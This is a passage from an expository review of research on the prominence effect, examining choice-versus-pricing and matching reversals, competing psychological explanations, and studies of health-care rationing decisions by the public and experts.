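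The environmental benefit did better in choice than in pricing, as the researchers had predicted from prominence. Slovic suggests that people can find nobler reasons for preferring clean air, but also that a better computer brings prices to mind, which would raise its value in the pricing task even if nobility had no influence on choice. We can't tell from the 41% how much each of these contributed. In 1994, Kahneman and Ritov also found reversals between choices and monetary values for environmental measures, though the pattern was somewhat different.

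With ordinary consumer goods, choice can favour enjoyment over usefulness more than pricing does. O'Donnell (2019), in *Essays on the Expression and Measurement of Consumer Preferences*, reports ten online experiments, also published with Ellen Evers. In each, one group chose between a useful good and a more enjoyable one, and another group stated the most they would pay for each. The enjoyable good did better in choice than in pricing in all ten experiments. Excluding people who were indifferent, an average of 36% favoured the useful good in choice, compared with 71% in pricing.

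The table gives five of these results, followed by two from experiments in which people received real goods:

| Useful good | Enjoyable good | Choices favouring the useful good | Prices favouring the useful good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can opener | Dutch chocolate bar | 25% | 86% |
| Rubbish bags | Two pints of ice cream | 28% | 86% |
| Toaster | Two cinema tickets | 43% | 79% |
| Healthy grain bar | Milk chocolate bar | 52% | 81% |
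| Pen | Chocolate bar | 13% | 26% |
| Hand sanitiser (real) | Chocolate square (real) | 56% | 71% |
| Toothpaste (real) | Chocolate bar (real) | 41% | 52% |

The gap for the can opener is 61 points, and O'Donoghue and colleagues calculate that symmetric errors could produce a gap of at most 50. The gaps for real goods are only 15 and 12 points, but they are harder to dismiss as careless answers to hypothetical questions. In the hand sanitiser experiment, each person in the pricing group received a dollar and stated the most they would pay for each item. The experimenter then drew a random price for one of the items. People who had offered at least that much bought the item at the random price, and the rest kept the dollar. Since an offer determines only whether someone buys, not what they pay, people do best by offering what the item is worth to them.

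People who have just received free money may be readier to spend it on treats, which could have distorted this comparison. In the toothpaste experiment, O'Donnell therefore added small amounts of cash to the goods in the choice task to make the total value similar in both groups. People still favoured the chocolate more in choice than in pricing.

This may not be a prominence effect. Enjoyment counted for more in choice than in pricing, but O'Donnell didn't ask people whether they considered it more important than usefulness. Many would probably say that a can opener is easier to justify than a chocolate bar. O'Donnell argues that people choose quickly, by how much they like each good, but have to think harder to set a price. When people picked which of two goods they would pay more for, they leaned towards the useful one, even though they didn't have to produce a number. When O'Donnell told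 people to deliberate before choosing, their choices were also closer to those implied by prices.

Market prices may also have influenced the results. According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, a paper in *Management Science*, questions about money lead people to compare an option with outside standards, such as what similar goods cost in shops. O'Donnell displayed retail prices in five of the ten online experiments, and the useful good cost more each time. Anyone who based their answers on those prices would have seemed to prefer the useful good. The effect also appeared when O'Donnell left the prices out, but people could still have relied on prices they knew, since they know roughly what many household goods cost.

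### When a price is evidence of prominence

How much a gap between choice and pricing reveals about prominence depends on which attribute is expressed in money. The two biases make these predictions about which attribute will count for more in choice than in pricing:

| Attribute expressed in money | If only prominence matters | If only scale compatibility matters |
|---|---|---|
| The secondary attribute | The prominent attribute | The prominent attribute |
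| The prominent attribute | The prominent attribute | The secondary attribute |
| Neither | The prominent attribute | Neither |

In the job example, pay is the secondary attribute. If people choose the interesting job but put a higher price on the dull one, either bias or both could be responsible. The gambles have the same problem if the chance of winning is the prominent attribute, so even a very high rate of reversals can't establish a prominence effect there.

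The test is more informative with people who care more about pay than about interesting work. For them, scale compatibility should make pay count for more in pricing, and prominence should make it count for more in choice. If they favour the better-paid job more when choosing than when pricing, prominence must have outweighed scale compatibility. If they favour it more when pricing, scale compatibility was stronger, but there could still be a smaller prominence effect.

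Options with no monetary attribute, such as two job candidates described by test scores, avoid this conflict. But people may still think of market salaries when they price a candidate, and the going rate may reflect one skill more than the other. Researchers can avoid money by using matching instead of pricing. They can leave out a different score for different groups, as Tversky and colleagues did with the costs and deaths in the traffic problem. If the prominent attribute counts for more in choice than in matching whichever score is missing, scale compatibility can't be the whole explanation.

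## Why does the more important attribute weigh more in choice?

Scale compatibility explains much of how people price bets, but it can't explain the traffic problem, where people's matching answers implied a preference for the cheaper programme whether they filled in a cost or a number of deaths. Something seems to make importance itself count for more in choice than in matching.

*The Prominence Effect*, Arithmetic of Compassion's introduction for general readers, says people default to the option that is better on "the most prominent or defensible attribute". The word "defensible" suggests one explanation, that people pick the option they can most easily justify. Slovic favoured this explanation from the start, but there are several competing ones.

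### A reason people can give

Someone who takes the interesting job can say that it is better on what matters most, without knowing how much salary the extra interest is worth. Taking the dull job is harder to justify, because an extra $15,000 a year is a good reason only if the extra interest is worth less than that. In matching, knowing that interest matters more doesn't tell people what salary to fill in.

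In *Choice Based on Reasons*, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson (1989) extended this idea to choice in general, proposing that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option supported by the best reasons. His experiments concerned two other effects. In the attraction effect, a brand gains customers when a similar but clearly worse brand appears beside it. In the compromise effect, a brand gains customers when it becomes the middle option. Both effects were usually stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others, so the need for a reason can change what people choose.

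If the same need produces the prominence effect, the effect should grow when people have to answer for their choices. Few experiments have tested this. *Structure Compatibility and Restructuring in Judgment and Choice* (Selart, 1996) provides the most direct test, using medical treatments scored from 0 to 100 on effectiveness (the prominent attribute) and pain relief.

In a matching task, forty students at Göteborg University valued one point of effectiveness, on average, as much as 1.89 points of pain relief. Selart then used this rate to build pairs of treatments for other students, giving the treatment with better pain relief a small extra advantage. In one pair, Treatment A scored 41 on effectiveness and 36 on pain relief, and Treatment B scored 36 and 46. At the average rate, A's 5-point lead in effectiveness is worth 9.45 points of pain relief, slightly less than B's 10-point lead.

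In three further experiments, with 80, 40 and 48 students, some chose between the treatments and others rated them. Half of each group expected their answers to stay confidential. The other half expected their answers to appear in a booklet for class discussion and had to explain them in writing. They wrote these explanations at the end in the 80-student experiment and after every answer in the other two.

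Accountability made no significant difference in any of the three. In the largest, the prominence effect in choice was slightly bigger when answers were confidential.

Selart allows that the manipulation may have been too weak, and a class discussion is a mild threat. The experiments were also small. The key comparison, between accountable and unaccountable choosers, involved 20 people per group in the largest experiment, 10 in the next and 12 in the last. With groups of 20, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. With the smaller groups, it would have to be 1.2 or 1.3. The experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of accountability.

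Accountability may also either strengthen or weaken the prominence effect, since a person who must explain a choice can look for the safest reason or think harder about both attributes. Selart describes earlier work by Simonson and Nye once as finding that accountability enlarged the effect and once as finding that people who justified each choice were less prone to such errors.

People may also want to justify a choice to themselves, even when it is confidential. The difference between private and public justification matters for the attraction effect (also called the decoy effect). In *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013) found that the effect disappeared when they prompted people to think about how they might regret their decision, but having to justify the decision to others did not reduce it. Selart varied only justification to others.

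Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects*, came at the problem from the other side, by comparing attributes instead of audiences. He separates three properties of an attribute:

- Evaluability is how easily people can judge the attribute without a comparison.
- Justifiability is whether people think the attribute should influence the decision.
- Prominence is the extra pull of the attribute when people have to choose.

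His ten studies had 9,187 participants, who read about medical aid projects. Some saw a single project. Others saw two side by side and either rated both and divided money between them, or had to pick one. The projects differed in one of seven ways, such as whether the patients were men or women, whether they were ill now or would be in a year, and whether donors knew who the patients were. In one version both projects helped the same number of people, and in another the project for the favoured group helped fewer, for example four women against six men.

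People preferred saving fewer lives now to saving more lives later, so they seem to have accepted timing as a good reason for a choice. They did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones. They favoured women over men only when they had to choose.

That last result is hard for the justification account to explain. If people thought a patient's sex was a good reason to help her first, they could have acted on it when they rated the projects or divided the money, but they didn't. A defender of the account could reply that a forced choice requires some reason, however poor, and that sex is the only one when two projects are otherwise identical. But then people are breaking a tie, which is the least interesting form of the prominence effect. Erlandsson also inferred justifiability from the pattern of people's preferences rather than asking them which reasons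 they would defend.

According to Evangelidis's *Preference Construction under Prominence*, people also rely more on the prominent attribute when its values seem reliable to them. This fits the justification account, because a doubtful figure is a poor reason for a choice. But it fits most other accounts equally well, because anyone comparing two options should discount a figure they don't trust.

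### Qualitative and quantitative thinking

Tversky and colleagues preferred an explanation called strategy compatibility. Choice requires only a qualitative answer ("this one"), which people can reach by ranking the attributes by importance, while matching requires a number, which they can reach only by making a trade-off. Selart's doctoral dissertation, *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice* (1994), gives two reasons why the task would influence people's thinking in this way. Switching between qualitative and quantitative thinking takes effort, and the form of the answer draws attention to information of the same form.

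On this account, the effect should be weaker whenever the answer is a number. Fischer and Hawkins found roughly this pattern, with the effect for ratings falling between those for choice and matching. Montgomery, Selart and colleagues, working in Sweden, did not find it in *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy* (1994). They gave 72 students eight problems, including versions of the production engineers and the traffic programmes. Each problem had four options, two that a pilot group had matched and two fillers. Half the students chose an option and half rated all four from 0 to 100.

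| Option | Share of choices | Share of highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Better on the prominent attribute | 65% | 64% |
| Matched with it, better on the secondary attribute | 17% | 21% |

A rating from 0 to 100 is plainly a quantitative answer, yet it favoured the prominent attribute as much as choice did.

A third of the students also thought aloud. Choosers made slightly more general remarks about the secondary attribute than about the prominent one, an average of 1.67 against 1.53. If they had been deciding lexicographically, they should have said little about the secondary attribute. They spoke more favourably of the prominent attribute, so they seem to have considered both before siding with the more important one. However, what people say while deciding is only a rough guide to how much each attribute counts.

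### Telling options apart or making them equal

Choice and matching also differ in the person's goal. A chooser has to find a difference between the options big enough to decide between them, while someone who is matching has to make the differences cancel out. In *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, Fischer, Carmon, Ariely and Zauberman (1999) proposed that this difference in goals drives the effect. According to their task-goal hypothesis, the prominent attribute gets more weight when the goal is to differentiate between options than when it is to equate them.

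To separate goals from strategies, researchers need tasks in which the form of the answer does not match the goal. One example is choice-based matching, a method from decision analysis in which a person makes a series of choices while the analyst changes one value until the person switches. Each answer is qualitative, but the goal is to find where the options are equal. Another is difference comparison, in which people compare a difference on one attribute with a difference on another, such as 8 points of technical knowledge with 15 points of human relations. The paper's three studies extended the prominence effect to these and other tasks. They strongly supported the task-goal hypothesis and cast doubt on competing explanations.

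Some older results also fit. In 1988, people judged whether $55 million was too high or too low, which is a qualitative answer about equality, and the results fell between those for choice and matching. Fischer and Hawkins's question about strength of preference allowed answers by degree, but the goal was still to tell the options apart, and the prominent attribute counted for about as much as in choice.

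Ratings are harder to classify, because someone can rate two jobs to find out which is better or just to describe each one. The hypothesis implies a strong effect mainly in the first case, so the effect should shrink when people see the options one at a time and have less reason to compare them. Montgomery and colleagues tested this with two extra groups of 12 students. The option that was better on the prominent attribute got the higher rating in 79% of cases when the matched options appeared side by side, and in 71% when they appeared one after the other. The drop was not significant, and most of the effect remained.

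The hypothesis predicts when the prominent attribute will gain weight, but it also leaves open why people use that attribute to tell options apart. A person could distinguish two jobs by salary just as well as by interest. Perhaps people look first at the most important attribute, or perhaps a difference there is the easiest to defend, in which case the justification account would explain why they use it.

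### Making one option look better

Montgomery proposed in 1983 that people make hard choices by changing how they see the options, which psychologists call restructuring. They pick a promising option and check it for disadvantages. If they find any, they try to remove them by playing up the option's strengths, playing down its weaknesses, offsetting a weakness with a strength, or merging several attributes into a broader one. They stop when the option seems at least as good as its rival in every respect. If people enlarge the difference on the more important attribute and shrink the difference on the less important one, the more important attribute will decide the choice.

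For example, in one of the eight problems in the 1994 experiment, students had to pick a book for a train journey. One book was much more interesting but would last only three hours instead of five. Many students dealt with this drawback by saying they could read slowly or read the book twice.

Students who chose produced an average of 5.88 such arguments, compared with 3.12 among those who rated the options, so people restructure more when they choose. But the raters favoured the prominent attribute just as much, which means that restructuring can't be the whole cause. The recordings also don't show whether an argument led to the choice or defended a choice the student had already made.

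Other tests also gave the theory little support. In an experiment from 1990 that Selart describes in the dissertation, students rated how attractive each score was before they judged the options. Choosers saw larger differences on the prominent attribute than people who rated the options one at a time, as the theory predicts, but people who rated the options side by side saw large differences too. In another experiment, the researchers made some problems personally relevant, because people should restructure more when more is at stake. The recordings showed no increase in restructuring, and the prominence effect in choices between two options changed in the direction opposite to the one predicted.

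These results also bear on justification, because telling oneself that a short book can be read twice is a way to justify a choice. People did this more when choosing, but they did not show a larger prominence effect.

### Setting one difference against another

The Swedish group's alternative explanation was structure compatibility. Anyone who fills in a missing pain relief score has to weigh the difference in pain relief against the difference in effectiveness. People can make the same comparison when they choose or rate, but they don't have to, so they can rely on the more important attribute. This account correctly predicts a prominence effect in ratings as well as in choice.

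It also predicts that the effect will depend on the size of the differences. Selart reasoned that people tend to compare small differences, as in matching, but to look only at the prominent attribute when differences are large. His three 1996 experiments therefore included pairs of options that differed by 5 points on effectiveness and pairs that differed by 40. The effect was significantly larger for the 40-point pairs in all three experiments, although in the one with 80 students this was clear only in ratings.

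This is weaker support than it seems, because the way Selart built the pairs changed the trade-off along with the size of the differences. These are typical pairs:

| Pair | Lead in effectiveness | Lead in pain relief | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, experiments with 80 and 40 students | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Wide, experiments with 80 and 40 students | 40 | 77 | 1.9 |
| Narrow, experiment with 48 students | 5 | 14 | 2.8 |
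| Wide, experiment with 48 students | 40 | 81 | 2.0 |

In the experiment with 48 students, someone who always values a point of effectiveness as much as 2.4 points of pain relief should pick better pain relief in the narrow pair and greater effectiveness in the wide one. This switch would look like an effect of width even though the person's exchange rate stayed the same. The effect of width was much stronger in this experiment than in the other two.

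In the other two experiments the break-even rates were almost equal, but in the wide pairs the less effective treatment scored as little as 1 out of 100 on effectiveness. People may reasonably think that no amount of pain relief makes up for a treatment that doesn't work. The students who supplied the exchange rate had seen only scores between 30 and 70, so we can infer little from their answers about scores as low as 1.

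A different test added a third attribute. Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, had 32 students match treatments and also rate them one at a time. Half of the students learned that the stated benefits would occur in only 25% of cases. If the chance of success is itself a prominent attribute, it should take some of the extra weight away from effectiveness. The table gives the number of pain relief points that a point of effectiveness was worth:

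| Group | Matching | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits certain | 1.85 | 4.25 |
| Benefits in 25% of cases | 1.52 | 2.32 |

Effectiveness had 2.3 times as much relative weight in rating as in matching when benefits were certain, and 1.5 times as much when they were uncertain. This drop was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out five students whose ratings gave no usable weight for pain relief.

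In a second experiment, 32 other students made trade-offs between the chance of success and the size of the benefit. They gave the chance of success more weight than the size of the benefit when matching, and still more weight when choosing or rating. This supports the assumption that people treat the chance of winning as the prominent attribute, which the prominence explanation of the gambling results relies on.

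### Errors in matching

All these accounts try to explain why choice favours the prominent attribute, but the effect could also come from a bias in matching. When people fill in a missing number, they may stay too close to the number shown for the other option, which is known as anchoring.

Suppose someone values one point of effectiveness as much as two points of pain relief, and Treatment A leads Treatment B by 5 points in effectiveness. B then needs a 10-point lead in pain relief to be equally good. If the person starts from A's pain relief score and stops after adding 7 points, the options will seem matched, but A is still better by the person's own standards, so choosing it is not an error.

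The direction of the bias depends on the blank. If the missing number is an effectiveness score, the same habit makes the gap in effectiveness too small, and each point of effectiveness then seems to be worth more pain relief than it is. The matching answers that Selart and colleagues collected in 1999 show this pattern. The figures are again points of pain relief per point of effectiveness:

| Option with the missing score | Effectiveness missing | Pain relief missing |
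|---|---|---|
| The more effective treatment | 1.49 | 1.35 |
| The treatment with better pain relief | 3.47 | 1.86 |

In both rows, effectiveness gets more weight when it is the attribute people fill in. Scale compatibility predicts the same thing, so the data don't distinguish it from anchoring. Neither idea explains why the second row is so much higher than the first. In the 1996 matching experiment, the averages ranged even more widely, from 0.83, at which effectiveness is not the more important attribute, to 3.73. They depended on which attribute people filled in and on the size of the differences.

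This is a serious problem for the experiment in which ratings and choices favoured the prominent attribute equally. The pilot group always filled in the secondary attribute score of the option that was better on the prominent attribute. Montgomery and colleagues left this score blank because they expected that to produce the largest prominence effect. If the pilot group stayed too close to the score they could see, the option that was better on the prominent attribute was better overall, and both choosers and raters had good reason to favour it. The equal percentages would then be a sign of a poor match, and weaker evidence against strategy compatibility.

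Montgomery and colleagues recognised this risk, but replied that in their 1990 experiment the same kind of matching had led to a nearly even split when people rated the options one at a time. However, when an extra group in their later study also rated the options one at a time, it favoured the prominent attribute 71% of the time. People in the 1990 experiment had first judged every score separately, which may have made them pay more attention to the secondary attribute.

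The ratings from 1999 are harder to dismiss. When benefits were certain, effectiveness had a relative weight of 4.25 in ratings, above the highest of the four matching figures, 3.47. However, that figure comes from only eight students.

Anchoring can't explain the prominence effect in general. If it did, the effect should reverse depending on which number people had to fill in. But in the traffic problem, only 4% of all matching answers favoured the programme with fewer deaths. If the four matching groups were about the same size, no more than about 16% of answers in any group can have favoured it. Anchoring also can't explain the choices between Slovic's typists, which involved no matching.

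### Comparisons that are hard to make

Economists have recently offered a more general theory of such inconsistencies. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, assume that people have stable preferences but can see only imprecisely which of two options is better. How imprecisely depends on the trade-offs involved. For options with several attributes, the ease of a comparison rises with this ratio:

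ratio = |difference in total value| ÷ sum of the absolute differences in value on each attribute

Suppose that in the choice between the two production engineers, a technical point is worth 2 and a human relations point is worth 1. Candidate X leads by 8 technical points, worth 16, and trails by 15 human relations points, worth 15. The total difference is 1 and the separate differences add up to 31, so the ratio is about 0.03 and the comparison is very hard. If one candidate were better on one attribute and no worse on the other, the ratio would be 1.

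In a choice between two options, a low ratio makes people less consistent, but they still pick the better option more than half the time. Shubatt and Yang tested this with 662 choices between phone plans, where the cheapest plan for a given customer was objectively right. When the same choice came up twice, people chose differently the second time about 5% of the time if one plan was better in almost every way, and more than four times as often if the trade-offs were hardest.

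Valuations are biased in a different way, because people who find it hard to compare an option with a list of prices tend to value it closer to the middle of the list. A long shot is hard to compare with cash, so people overprice it, but they price a nearly certain bet about right. This produces the familiar preference reversals without any change in the weights of the attributes. The reversals should therefore disappear if people value the bets in something other than money. In the experiments they did, on average, when people stated an equally attractive chance of winning a fixed prize. The same happened with delayed payments when people stated an equally attractive delay.

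Shubatt and Yang derive reversals only for gambles and delayed payments. For riskless options with several attributes, such as jobs or job candidates, they derive how noisy choices will be and when decoys will work, but not a gap between choice and matching. One could extend the theory by assuming that matching answers drift towards the middle of the range people consider. But in the model each attribute has the same weight in choice as in valuation, and importance has no special role. The drift would favour one option or the other depending on the missing number and the range, so the traffic problem counts against this extension as it does against anchoring.

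### Is the prominent attribute just the easiest to justify?

The table compares the explanations with four findings. "Silent" means that an account makes no prediction.

| Explanation | More weight in choice than in matching | Strong effect in ratings | No significant effect of accountability in Selart's experiments | Matching answers depend on the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Yes | Only if people feel a need to justify ratings | No, unless the tests were too weak | Silent |
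| Strategy compatibility | Yes | No | Yes | Silent |
| Task goals | Yes | Only if people rate options to tell them apart | Yes | Silent |
| Restructuring | Yes | No | No, unless the tests were too weak | Silent |
| Structure compatibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Silent |
| Anchoring | Only for some blanks | Yes, if the options were badly matched | Yes | Yes |
| Imprecise comparison | Not derived for riskless options | Silent | Silent | Yes, for gambles and delayed payments |

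Structure compatibility has the best record in tests, but the group that proposed it ran most of them, and the evidence for its most distinctive prediction, about the size of the differences, comes from badly balanced pairs. It also has much in common with strategy compatibility and the task-goal hypothesis. On all three accounts, people give the secondary attribute proper weight when the task makes them work out a trade-off and neglect it when they can answer without one, and this shared claim is well supported. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which feature of matching leads people to give the secondary attribute more weight.

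There is much less evidence that people choose the prominent attribute because it is the easiest to justify. The evidence for this claim consists of the explanations people give, the reluctance of Slovic's participants to accept that two typists were equally good, and the influence of accountability on the attraction and compromise effects. But Selart's three experiments on accountability and the prominence effect itself found no significant difference, and they were too small to rule much out. Earlier work by Simonson and Nye may suggest otherwise, but Selart describes it in two conflicting ways.

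Selart's experiments also did not separate importance from defensibility, which usually go together. A car buyer may care most about looks but find safety easier to defend. When this buyer moves from matching to choice, safety should gain weight if justification causes the effect, and looks should gain weight if importance does. Until someone tests this with enough people, "easiest to justify" is a plausible guess about why the prominent attribute counts for more in choice, and researchers should not include it in the definition of the effect.

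## How strong is the effect in decisions about health?

The prominence effect is likely to be strong in decisions about health, because most people think patients' lives matter more than money and find that view easy to defend. Health systems still have to trade lives against money, since money spent on one group of patients can't pay for the treatment of another.

### Safety against cost

Persson and colleagues tested this trade-off with the match-then-choose design. In their first study, 1,217 Swedish adults imagined that their job was to divide resources between medical treatments. In the cancer scenario, the cheaper treatment kills 1% of about 1,000 patients, or 10 people, and the safer one kills nobody. In the other scenario, about 300 people are bedridden and in severe pain from slipped discs. Both treatments cure them, but the cheaper one leaves 2%, or 6 people, paralysed from the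 waist down.

People answered some unrelated questions between the matching task, in which they filled in the cost of the safer treatment, and the choice of which treatment to fund. The instructions for the choice allowed anyone who found the two treatments equally attractive to flip a coin.

Persson and colleagues then gave an English version, with costs in dollars, to people on the mailing list of the International Society on Priorities in Health, a forum for researchers, clinicians and managers who work on how health systems set priorities. Of these experts, 126 completed it.

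| Group | Scenario | Usable prices | Chose the safer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Cancer | 660 of 1,217 (54%) | 90% |
| Public | Slipped disc | 844 of 1,217 (69%) | 94% |
| Experts | Cancer | 107 of 126 (85%) | 81% |
| Experts | Slipped disc | 113 of 126 (90%) | 86% |

Coin flips would have given 50%. Even the lowest figure, 81%, is above the 78% average for the ten pairs in Slovic's second experiment.

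The percentages don't measure how far from indifference people would go before switching to the other option. Persson and colleagues predict that people would accept a substantial increase in cost first, but they didn't ask participants about this.

### How good were the prices?

Dropping the unusable answers was right, but their high rate is a problem. If someone writes that the safer cancer treatment should cost 1 million kronor, the same as the riskier one, they later choose between two equally priced treatments, one of which causes no deaths, and anybody would take that one. Someone who refuses on principle to put a price on a death hasn't stated a trade-off between money and deaths that a later choice could contradict. But of all 1,217 participants, only about 49% gave a usable price for the safer cancer treatment and then chose it.

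The usable prices may also contain errors. In a supplement to the paper, Persson and colleagues sort participants into four groups by the price they had put on the safer treatment and give the share of each group that chose it:

| Stated price | Public, cancer | Public, slipped disc | Experts, cancer | Experts, slipped disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 96% | 96% | 96% | 83% |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 85% | 92% |
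| Third quarter | 90% | 93% | 81% | 88% |
| Highest quarter | 79% | 90% | 62% | 78% |

In the cancer scenario, people who had named a higher price chose the safer treatment less often. Among the 26 experts with the highest prices, the 62% result could easily be due to chance.

Errors in matching would produce this kind of slope. Some people write a lower price than they would accept, so the safer treatment later looks cheap to them. Others write too high a price and later find the treatment expensive. Sorting by price puts more people who wrote too low a price in the top row and more who wrote too high a price in the bottom row. However, if both errors were equally common and there were no prominence effect, about half of people would choose the safer treatment overall. Even in the bottom row, 79% of the public chose it in the cancer scenario.

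Error alone could explain the result only if most people named too low a price, perhaps because they anchored on the visible cost of the riskier treatment. Persson and colleagues can't rule this out but consider it unlikely, because Slovic had already shown that faulty matching does not account for the pattern and because the experts have experience of both matching and choosing. The first reason rests on two very small experiments about cigarettes and typists. The second is better, since the experts gave far more usable prices and most of them still chose the safer treatment. But they chose it less often than the public did, which would also be expected if poor matching had inflated the public's figures.

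Another limit is that the safer treatment had no risk in either scenario. Persson and colleagues cite Zhang and Slovic's earlier finding that avoiding harm completely is a powerful reason for choosing an option, and accept that the effect might be weaker if the risks were 1% and 2% instead of 0% and 1%. That comparison would be more typical of the decisions health systems face, because most treatments carry some risk.

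Persson and colleagues conclude that health systems are likely to neglect opportunity costs, meaning what else the money could have achieved. That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested. An expert might say that the safer cancer treatment would be as attractive as the riskier one if it cost $150,000 per patient, which is $50,000 more. At that price, funding it for 1,000 patients would cost an extra $50 million and prevent 10 deaths. Whether that is a bad use of money depends on what else $50 million could do for patients. The scenarios included no other use for the money, and participants were instructed to consider only the information in front of them. They had the same information in both tasks, so their matching and choice responses were still inconsistent, but their choices did not involve denying treatment to other patients.

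### Patients on both sides

Cost is one of several things that can compete with health. Other researchers have set health against financial concerns in the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) set survival against quality of life in cancer treatment. Erlandsson and colleagues had people choose between groups of patients, where favouring one group could mean helping fewer people.

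In most of their dilemmas, the two projects cost the same and raised each treated patient's chance of survival from 30% to 70%, but they helped different groups, such as children and adults. The researchers again had people match the projects before choosing between them. In the first study, 940 Swedish students gave usable matches, and 150 of them made their choices at least a month later. In the second, 435 Americans from the online platform Mechanical Turk chose within minutes of matching. In both studies, the researchers encouraged people to choose at random if they found the projects equally attractive.

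Someone who says that treating 100 children is worth as much as treating 100 adults later chooses between those two groups. They have valued the groups equally, and the groups differ only in age, so they can choose only by age or at random. Someone who says that 100 children are worth 150 adults also later chooses between two groups they have valued equally, but these differ in both age and number, so they could choose by either. If they choose the children, 50 fewer people are treated.

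The table shows these two groups separately. Some results in the last two rows come from small numbers of people, and only the first study included the dilemma about responsibility.

| Project people were expected to favour | Equal numbers, first study | Equal numbers, second study | Fewer patients, first study | Fewer patients, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, not adults | 82% | 88% | 73% | 83% |
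| Patients with healthier habits, not smokers and drinkers | 89% | 83% | 69% | 73% |
| Compatriots, not foreigners | 94% | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Existing patients, not future ones | 100% | 98% | 74% | 82% |
| No side effects, not a small risk of a deadly one | 93% | 97% | 59% | 59% |
| Women, not men | 84% | 82% | 70% | 60% |
| Patients who would otherwise certainly die | 77% | 52% | 66% | 37% |
| Patients with a disease the participant partly caused | 69% | – | 39% | – |

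In every row, people favoured the expected project less often when it meant helping fewer patients, so a good part of the effect in the equal-numbers columns looks like tie-breaking. But clear majorities still chose to help fewer patients when the project favoured children, patients with healthier habits, compatriots or existing patients. The majority for treatments without side effects was small, and in the first study it could have been due to chance.

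The result for women comes almost entirely from participants who valued men and women equally when matching. In the second study, 95% did so, and only 15 people chose between fewer women and more men. Among those who had valued the sexes equally, 91% of women and 74% of men chose the project for women.

Erlandsson and colleagues also report totals for each dilemma, but these are harder to interpret because they include people whose matches went against the expected preference. Someone who writes that 75 adults are worth 100 children values adults more, and then faces a choice in which the children's project helps more people. In the second study, people in this position chose the project they were expected to favour in 296 of 300 choices across the first six dilemmas of the table. Some of them had probably misunderstood the task. As the researchers note, a person might think an adult is 75%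 as important as a child and write 75, when that view calls for a number above 100.

The order of the projects could have distorted the first study's results. When the students chose between two identical projects, 61% picked the one that came first, and in five of the first six dilemmas the favoured project always came first. The second study varied the order, and the preferences for those six projects remained, so order can't be their main cause.

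The two research teams' results on side effects differ a great deal. Among members of the Swedish public whose matches had placed extra value on a risk-free treatment, 90% or more chose it when it cost more money. When it meant treating fewer patients, only 59% of such participants chose it in each of the two studies. The scenarios differ in other ways, and "small risk" is vaguer than 1%. Still, the most obvious reason for the gap is that people find it easier to treat money as secondary to safety than to treat other patients' lives that way.

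### The dilemma that did not replicate

In the dilemma about certain death, one treatment raises the chance of survival from 0% to 40% and the other from 30% to 70%. Each saves 40 more lives per 100 patients treated. Erlandsson and colleagues expected people to favour the first, because people tend to give extra weight to changes that start from certain death. In the matching task, however, 58% of the students and 59% of the Americans placed more value on treating patients who already had a 30% chance.

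The students' choices went the other way, with 79% picking the project that prevented certain deaths. Only 46% of the Americans picked it, which is not clearly different from an even split. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that a project in which most treated patients still die creates a bad feeling, and that this feeling had faded after a month for the students but not after a few minutes for the Americans. They also suggest that the students who replied to the invitation were more conscientious than the online workers. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the studies differed in both the delay and the type of participant.

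A dilemma about the size of the patient group failed in a different way. One project drew its patients from 200 people in need and the other from 1,000. Most students who filled in a missing number of patients valued helping the smaller group more, but most who filled in a missing chance of survival valued helping the larger group more. Erlandsson and colleagues left this dilemma out of their analysis because matching answers that depend so much on which value is missing are a poor benchmark for choices.

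### Are experts less prone to the effect?

In the study of treatment costs, the experts chose the safer treatment 8 or 9 percentage points less often than the public, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. It may not come from expertise, though. Far more of the experts gave usable prices, so the comparison sets nearly all of the experts against the part of the public that was willing and able to put a price on safety. Counting everyone who completed the survey reverses the order:

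| Scenario | Public who gave a usable price and chose the safer treatment | Experts who did so |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 49% | 69% |
| Slipped disc | 65% | 77% |

This second comparison isn't fair either, because people without a usable price could not show the effect. We therefore can't tell from the two tables which group is more prone to it. Among the public, people who had worked or trained in health care chose the safer treatment about as often as everyone else.

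Persson and colleagues say the effect was strong among people who make such decisions. Most of their experts had some experience of priority setting, and those who did chose the safer treatment in 82% and 87% of cases. But 57% had worked on priority setting as researchers, and only 20%, about 25 people, as policymakers.

A larger comparison of professionals and the public comes from Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, with data from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked 2,007 members of the American public and 1,256 clinicians, many of them nurses, which patient should get the only ventilator or, for half of the public, the only dose of a drug. These were the two main candidates for the ventilator:

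| Patient | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Life expectancy after survival | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years | 2.75 |
| B | 21% | 15 years | 3.15 |

Participants then picked their favourite from a list of rationing policies. One policy, favouring the highest chance of survival, selects A, and two others, favouring the longest life expectancy or the most expected years, select B. Some participants also saw a third patient, which could change the answer. Of those who favoured one of these three policies, 43% of the public and 44% of the clinicians had chosen a different patient from the one their policy selects.

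Their figures imply that about 56% of the clinicians who wanted to maximise expected years had chosen against that policy. Almost all of these clinicians must have chosen A, because hardly any clinician picked the third patient. The prominence effect would produce this pattern if the chance of survival is the prominent attribute, and slightly more clinicians thought that a policy should consider the chance of survival (96%) than life expectancy (91%). But the clinicians may instead have chosen without multiplying the two numbers. Heydari and colleagues did not include a matching task, so they can't separate these explanations. Their data do show that medical training did not make people's choices more consistent with their principles.

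### Priority lists and policymakers

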